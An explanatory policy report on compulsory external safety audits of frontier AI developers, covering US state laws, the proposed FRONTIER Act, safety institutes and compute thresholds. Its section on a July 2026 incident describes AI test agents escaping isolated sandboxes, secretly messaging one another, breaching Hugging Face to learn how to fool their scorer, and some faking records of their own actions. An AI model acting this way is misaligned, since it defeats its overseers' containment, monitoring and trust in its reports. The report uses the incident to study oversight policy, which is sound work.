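# Mandatory external safety audits for large AI training runs, and the role of a national AI safety institute in certifying them

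## What an external safety audit of an AI developer is

An external safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a structured check by outsiders of the company's models or of how it controls their dangers. In 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring yearly audits of this kind for companies that train the largest models. A bill in the US Congress would extend this requirement nationwide. Elsewhere, including in the United Kingdom, outsiders usually need a company's consent to see its unreleased models and internal records.

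These audits concern catastrophic risk, the chance that a single incident kills many people or does very large damage. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The harm must come from a model that gives someone otherwise unavailable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, that attacks or steals without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user.

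Writers on the subject use the word "audit" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "auditing" for work in which auditors have deep, secure access to non-public information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. That definition excludes tests by a researcher who has only public access to a chatbot.

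### Training runs, and why the law counts operations

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process for weeks or months. A training run is one such computation, whether it produces a new model or substantially changes an old one. Engineers measure its size by its training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications, written as a power of ten.

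The usual threshold in American law is 10^26 operations. A data center with 20,000 chips, each completing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach that threshold. The FRONTIER Act's count also includes later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

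Danger is hard to define in a statute. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer knows roughly how much computing it has booked before a run begins. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that language models' errors fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, which made the size of a run a reasonable first estimate of the model's ability. The price of a very large run also keeps universities and small firms outside the rules without lawmakers having to name the companies they cover.

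In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses 10^25. Training size is only a rough proxy for risk, since a model just above the threshold may be less harmful than one below it, so the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties also depend on a company's revenue and spending.

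A training run triggers the audit requirement, which applies to the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Its auditors would then spend most of their time examining its written safety rules, records and models, including models used only internally.

### One developer, five different things

Dunmore AI, a fictional company, has just trained a model named D4 with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework contains two promises that an outsider can check. If a model scores above 50 percent on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, Dunmore will release it only behind filters that block such help. It will also give no more than 50 employees access to the model's weights.

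Outside biologists run the virus test on D4, and it scores 62 percent. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The result describes D4 only under the conditions of that test, and even that is uncertain because, as CDT notes, it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. The score also doesn't show who can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one component, tested in isolation, as if it stood for the whole organization. They add that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not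 released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a check limited to released products would have missed it.

A compliance auditor instead looks for departures from the framework. At Dunmore, she confirms that the filters were running on the day D4 launched. She then finds from the access logs that 71 people can open the weights, and reports a material deviation. The FRONTIER Act would require such an audit every year from each "large frontier developer". The report would cover whether the company substantially complied with its framework, where and why it departed from it, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor would not have to question the framework's rules. If Dunmore had set its threshold at 95 percent, D4's score of 62 would have required no filters, and the company would have passed on that point.

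An adequacy assessor judges the line by deciding whether the framework, if the company follows it, keeps risk acceptably low. The assessor asks why the line is at 50 percent, whether the filters hold against a determined attacker, and whether 50 people with access to the weights are already too many. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, describes the bill's two checks the same way: one outsider certifies that the company complies with its own framework, and another assesses whether the framework is good enough. The second check would apply only to "very large" developers and would run continuously, with a report at least every six months. It would test whether mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Dunmore could easily pass one check and fail the other, by following a lax framework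 exactly or by neglecting a sound one.

A license applies to the auditor and is not a judgment about Dunmore. Under the bill, only licensed bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), could carry out adequacy assessments. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it would use. It could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The yearly compliance auditor would not need a license, but would have to demonstrate competence and have no financial stake in the company.

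A certificate is a formal statement by an authorized body that a developer or a model meets a stated standard. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not create one, although it uses the verb "certify" repeatedly. The lead auditor would certify the results of the compliance audit. The IVO's responsible official would certify that the assessment report is accurate and that the organization was qualified to write it and has no conflicts of interest. Neither certification would be a government finding that D4 is safe, and Dunmore would not need such a finding before releasing D4. A proposal for a national institute to "certify" audits could mean that the institute would license the auditors, approve their reports, or issue its own certificate, so it helps to ask which is meant.

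### AI safety institutes and their changing names

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI and develops testing methods and standards. The first two date from November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, set up earlier that year, into the AI Safety Institute. The same week, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed.

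Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

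The American body's acronym changed again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to CAISSI, and both names in documents of that year refer to the same body. On September 29 President Trump signed an order directing executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order does not change earlier regulations and contracts. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December some agencies were still using "AI" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), as do the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

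A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have written the American institute, CAISI, into statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two lead sponsors, described its outside verifiers as "CAISI-licensed". The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

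### The regimes in December 2026

Three states have passed closely related laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and IAPP's *The new frontier* says an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment with California". Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding an audit requirement.

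California has started to regulate AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 allows only auditors on a new state registry to offer or conduct AI audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether to license auditors.

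All federal safety reviews and audits of AI models now in force are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, set up what Roll Call (2026) described as voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that the order asks companies to allow 30 days of government review before release. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes voluntary safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

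| Regime | Legal status | Outside checks compulsory? | Who performs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, enacted mid-2026 | Yes, an audit every year | Independent third party |
| California SB 53 | Law, in effect since January 1, 2026 | No | The developer assesses itself and reports on any outside help |
| California SB 813 | Law, enacted 2026 | No; provides for standards for verifiers | IVOs, once standards exist |
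| California AB 1405 | Law, enacted 2026 | No; restricts who may sell AI audits | Auditors on the state registry |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | No | The developer, which reports to a state office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Partly: testing is a duty, and a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | The developer, outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Office or experts it appoints |
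| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill, introduced July 23, 2026 | Would be: yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy assessment for the largest | Independent third party; licensed IVO |
| American AI Security Act | Federal proposal, not enacted | Nothing in force | No one yet |
| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order, June 2026 | No | Federal agencies |
| United Kingdom | No audit statute | No | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers |

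The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the American texts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had received no hearing by September 17, when Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for one in November. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

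On November 19, Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the July bill, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on frontier developers. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes that clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In the biggest change, the revision would displace only weaker state laws, so a state could keep an audit rule stricter than the federal one. It would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico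 reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Her party will control the House from January, and with it the committee that holds the bill. People close to the subject disagree about whether that is enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia and the privacy advocate Alan Butler, speaking at a Washington panel on December 1, both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers are weighing compulsory audits of their own.

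## Deciding whether audits should be compulsory

A government can rely on AI companies' promises to be audited, make the companies publish their own risk assessments, or require outside audits by law. The United States has examples of all three. Six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord of September 2026, California's SB 53 makes developers publish their own assessments, and Illinois requires a yearly audit. California also gives AI developers a reason to hire an auditor for catastrophic risk without requiring it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can help a company limit its liability if its AI does harm.

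Companies that want an outside check can already get one. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A legal requirement therefore matters most when a company would refuse an audit or accept one only on its own terms.

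### The argument for a legal duty

Under a law like SB 53, a company has to publish its safety rules and results, but it still picks the tests, runs them and decides what the scores mean. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework". She has a stake in a proposed remedy, the independent verification organization, because she and colleagues at the nonprofit Fathom developed the idea.

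Competition also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a company that holds back a model to fix a safety problem loses time and money while its rivals carry on. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training, and it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If every rival had to meet the same requirement, the careful company would lose less by meeting it. A voluntary scheme wouldn't have this effect, because the least careful company can stay out or hire an undemanding auditor.

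Finally, the harm would fall mostly on outsiders. Customers can stop buying a bad product, but an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack on a hospital would hurt people who never dealt with the developer and could not have asked for an audit. Suing afterwards helps them little if the damage is more than the company can pay.

Companies judge the safety of their own training runs, and their mistakes could harm people outside the company. These are good reasons for some independent check, but they don't by themselves justify making it compulsory, because a company might agree to one voluntarily. Competitive pressure, however, makes voluntary agreement unreliable. The whole argument also depends on an auditor noticing what the company missed, which the July 2026 break-in gives a way to test.

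### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as a very large number of agents, each in an isolated virtual computer. Some of the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to find out. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

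OpenAI then invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents already had a way to produce the answers to their exercises, and they mostly targeted Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's own account places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes their focus on the scorer.

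METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded this question, along with the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's planned fixes. The public therefore has to rely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish about whether the safeguards worked, which is the question an auditor would care about most.

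That account is fairly damning. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it applies to its public products. It monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what the messages meant.

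A check at release would have come too late to prevent a break-in during internal testing. An outside tester who attacked the isolated computers in June might well have passed them too, because OpenAI had tested them itself and the agents escaped through software flaws that were unknown at the time.

A compliance audit would have had a better chance of at least finding the neglected warning. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model. An auditor could test the incident process by sampling staff reports and tracing who acted on each one. But the auditor comes once a year, and the July tests began only six weeks after the late May warning. If the framework did not commit the developer to monitoring internal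 tests, the missing monitors would not violate it.

The adequacy assessment fits the failure best. Under the bill, it covers a developer's monitoring of risks as well as its written framework, and the assessor works continuously. Asking a company to list every place where its strongest models run without a monitor takes no new science, and a truthful answer in June would have included hacking tests with reduced safeguards. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, but this type of failure was already known. In May 2026, METR published a report, with contributions from OpenAI, on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. However, METR had no authority to require a change.

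METR's investigators also wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that the company is legally required to admit would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What companies have promised

The fullest voluntary alternative in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

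- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes making sure that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

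On paper, the promise would have been relevant to the July break-in, because it covers training as well as release and the external auditor would ask the question about safeguards that METR had to leave out. But the accord creates no new legal requirement and carries no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

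### The case against, and the replies

Critics' strongest argument against compulsory audits is that the science behind them is immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules and found that it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". In its view, outside audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Hadfield, who favors a mandate, concedes much of this, writing that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model and still "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy writer Dean Ball also doubts that a government safety standard would stay relevant for more than a few months.

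The science of safety testing is immature, and how much this matters depends on what the law requires the auditor to find out. An auditor can count the people with access to a model's weights from an access log, but judging whether the model's remaining risk is acceptable requires the science that is missing. Hadfield argues that a mandate would fund that science, because licensed verifiers would attract investment and talent that small nonprofits cannot. That is a prediction, and verifiers might instead settle for whatever methods the government accepts. Anthropic (2026) proposes a more modest duty, in which the developer runs its own tests and writes its own risk report, and an outside evaluator with access to the models publishes a review saying where it disagrees. Such reviews can be useful even while the tests are poor.

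A related worry is false assurance, in which a clean audit leads people to trust a dangerous model. In the July investigation, about 7 percent of the agent transcripts that METR assessed showed an agent faking parts of the record of its own actions. The fakes were small trials, but an auditor who relies on a developer's logs could be relying on records faked by the model under audit. Companies might also look for the most generous evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

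Voluntary audits carry the same danger, however. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord's audits and reviews "should give people more confidence" in each company's technology, but at the time no outsider could check whether any had taken place. A statute can at least set the scope of an audit and require the auditor to publish any disagreement, whereas a private contract might not.

Market-minded critics worry more about capture, in which the largest firms shape the rules and then use them for protection. The newsletter amuse on X argues that a big compliance department is a fixed cost, so a firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a small laboratory with a better idea runs out of money. It cites a 2025 Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine, which describes audit procedures as prone to capture, and similar warnings from the Heritage Foundation. It also reports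 that Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies being the ones to ask for rules.

In August OpenAI urged California to add requirements to SB 53, which, as Fortune (2026) noted, broke with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. The request is weak evidence of its motive, because a company would lobby for a mandate whether it wanted to shut out rivals or to be careful without falling behind. It is more useful to ask who would have to pay for audits. The FRONTIER Act would require the yearly audit only of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the newsletter itself accepts that a garage laboratory would not immediately face a federal licensing board. Regulatory capture could still happen through audit methods, if assessors learn to treat one large company's way of working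 as the only responsible one.

The shortage of assessors makes these problems worse. The newsletter compares it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the queue amounts to a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, study the assessor market every year, which the newsletter calls "useful and late". A legislature could phase in the audit requirement as assessors become available.

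The last objection is that audits would slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as an entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which appears to cover a foreign company that sells to Americans, but American auditors would have trouble getting into a laboratory in Beijing. However, the bill does not make a release wait for the auditor's approval, so most of the cost would be staff time and fees. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required approval before every release. Accidents also cause delays. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards.

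### California's retreat from a mandate

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois did. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

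His veto message did not single out the audits. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system would operate in high-risk settings, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

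Newsom then gathered a group of academics and industry experts, and their advice led to SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law protects whistleblowers, sets up a channel for reporting safety incidents and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025), but it leaves out the compulsory audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state first makes companies produce evidence because rules that come too early may lock in bad policy, while rules that come too late may leave people exposed. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

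California has since been moving back toward audits. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and nine days later he ordered officials to carry out parts of them about a year early. The order also raises the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier companies. The laws themselves do not require audits, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another September law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots. Oddly, California now requires audits of these chatbots but not of models that might help someone build a weapon.

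### Who wants what

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the accord, and both say it should not be the final step. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic writes that "Self-assessment is not enough." It wants a law requiring large developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months. It also wants some means of blocking or deterring the release of dangerous models, but leaves the method open. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Coin Insider that frontier models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing".

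OpenAI came to this position more gradually. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked for mandatory national rules for a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He acknowledged that the company now backed some bills it had previously declined to endorse. At a meeting with lawmakers, he supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent body judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

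Meta has publicly supported the voluntary version. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", and his post did not ask for a law. This position is close to Trump's view that the companies should police themselves.

Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, disagrees with the companies. He told CBS News that "they probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X. Fathom's position is between theirs and that of the market-minded critics. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants the law to create "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom also wants the government to be able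 to push companies to fix weaknesses early, and considers the FRONTIER Act too slow in this respect. The critics at amuse on X would accept some legal duties, provided that assessors publish their waiting times, give written reasons when a model fails, and let developers take their evidence to another assessor.

### When each side's argument is strongest

The case for compulsory audits is strong when a company's failure would harm people outside it and the company can refuse auditors or limit what they ask. Both were true of OpenAI in July. The case is even stronger when the auditor's questions can be answered by looking up facts, such as which tests ran without monitoring or what happened to a warning from staff. A legislature that starts with such questions need not wait for better tests.

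Opponents of compulsory audits have the better argument against a law that asks an auditor to declare a model safe, because no one can yet support such a verdict. Their case is stronger if every model needs that verdict before release and only a few assessors can give it. It is stronger still if the law covers companies too small to keep an assessor on retainer.

The accord will provide some evidence about the premise on competition. If all six companies hire auditors whose scope they do not control and publish the findings, a mandate would add little for them, though it would still bind companies that never signed. If some of them break the promise while their rivals keep it, the voluntary approach will have failed in the way supporters of a mandate predict.

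## Setting the size threshold for training runs and developers

American lawmakers mostly combine two tests to decide which companies must be audited, one for the computation used to develop a company's models and one for its revenue or spending. A company must be audited only if it exceeds both thresholds. Companies can calculate both figures from their own records, though neither figure measures danger.

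### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying four numbers: how many chips it uses, how many operations each chip can complete per second at full speed, what share of that speed the chips reach in practice (their utilization), and how many seconds the run lasts. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can complete 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and utilization is 40 percent:

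- Full speed: 20,000 × 2 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
- Actual speed: 40 percent of that, or 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second.
- Total over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds): about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

This run ends just above the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations. The total depends on utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 30 percent of full speed, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25 and the law would not cover the model. The run reaches the threshold at about 32 percent. A regulator who wants a reliable figure therefore needs the data center's logs, because the manufacturer's stated speed gives only an upper limit.

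Engineers can also estimate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 operations, which is again about 1.2 × 10^26. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, engineers count only that fraction. The two estimates draw on different records, so a large gap between them suggests that one set of records is incomplete.

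Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its main run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention abandoned runs, small experiments or the computation another model uses to write training data, so developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether these count.

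Each developer calculates its own compute total, and the government would have little to check it against. The bill would create a public register of large frontier developers, but they would have to list only their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that put its total at 9.5 × 10^25 would file nothing, and no auditor would check that figure. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a short compute report from any developer above a lower figure, such as 10^25.

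### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The lowest tier, frontier developers, includes any company that has begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each release, but no outsider reviews their work.

A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It must undergo the yearly compliance audit. A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, and it must also retain a licensed IVO for the adequacy assessment. Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for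 advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

A company recalculates its tier on the first day of each month. Spending counts whether the company books it as an expense or as an investment. The definition of spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large for a popular chatbot. All of a company's revenue counts, so a retailer that trained a frontier model would have to include its retail sales.

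Both totals include a company's affiliates, which should stop a group from splitting itself into small firms. However, the House bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

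The table applies the federal tiers and the Illinois test to Dunmore AI and three other fictional companies. The Illinois test requires revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue, 36 months | Revenue, last calendar year | AI spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore AI | 3 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment | Audit |
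| Halden Systems | 2 × 10^26 | $900 million | $450 million | $2.5 billion | Compliance audit | No audit |
| Kestrel Research | 4 × 10^26 | $6 million | $3 million | $8 billion | No outside review | No audit |
| Pellow Motors | 9 × 10^25 | $40 billion | $15 billion | $11 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Kestrel has trained the largest model of the four and has spent eight times the spending threshold for a compliance audit. It is exempt because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, and Kestrel has almost no customers. It would not even have to write a frontier AI framework. The Secretary of Commerce could still restrict its models in an emergency, but would have no auditor's report to help identify one.

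Supporters of a revenue test usually say it protects startups. That makes sense when the only other test is compute, but a company that has already spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. A better defense is that a laboratory without customers exposes fewer people to its models, although the July break-in at Hugging Face weakens this argument because it began in an internal test. Congress could keep the revenue test for most companies but require an audit at very high spending, perhaps $5 billion, regardless of revenue.

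Pellow Motors escapes differently, by staying under the compute threshold. Performance improves slowly and smoothly with compute, so cutting a run from 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 makes a model only slightly less capable. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes critics' worry that thresholds like these create a "regulatory cliff". The FRONTIER Act's tiers soften the cliff at the financial threshold by adding duties in steps, but a company below the compute threshold still has no duties, whatever it earns or spends.

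### The thresholds in the states and the EU

Illinois, California and New York place their heavier duties on companies that have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028.

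| Regime | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Illinois, California and New York, heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year |
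| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | $5 million spent on a single model | $100 million spent in the past year |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations, or official designation | None |

California and New York arrived at the $500 million revenue threshold by narrowing earlier versions of their legislation. California legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025, then raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. New York's original law defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A later amendment replaced this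 test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

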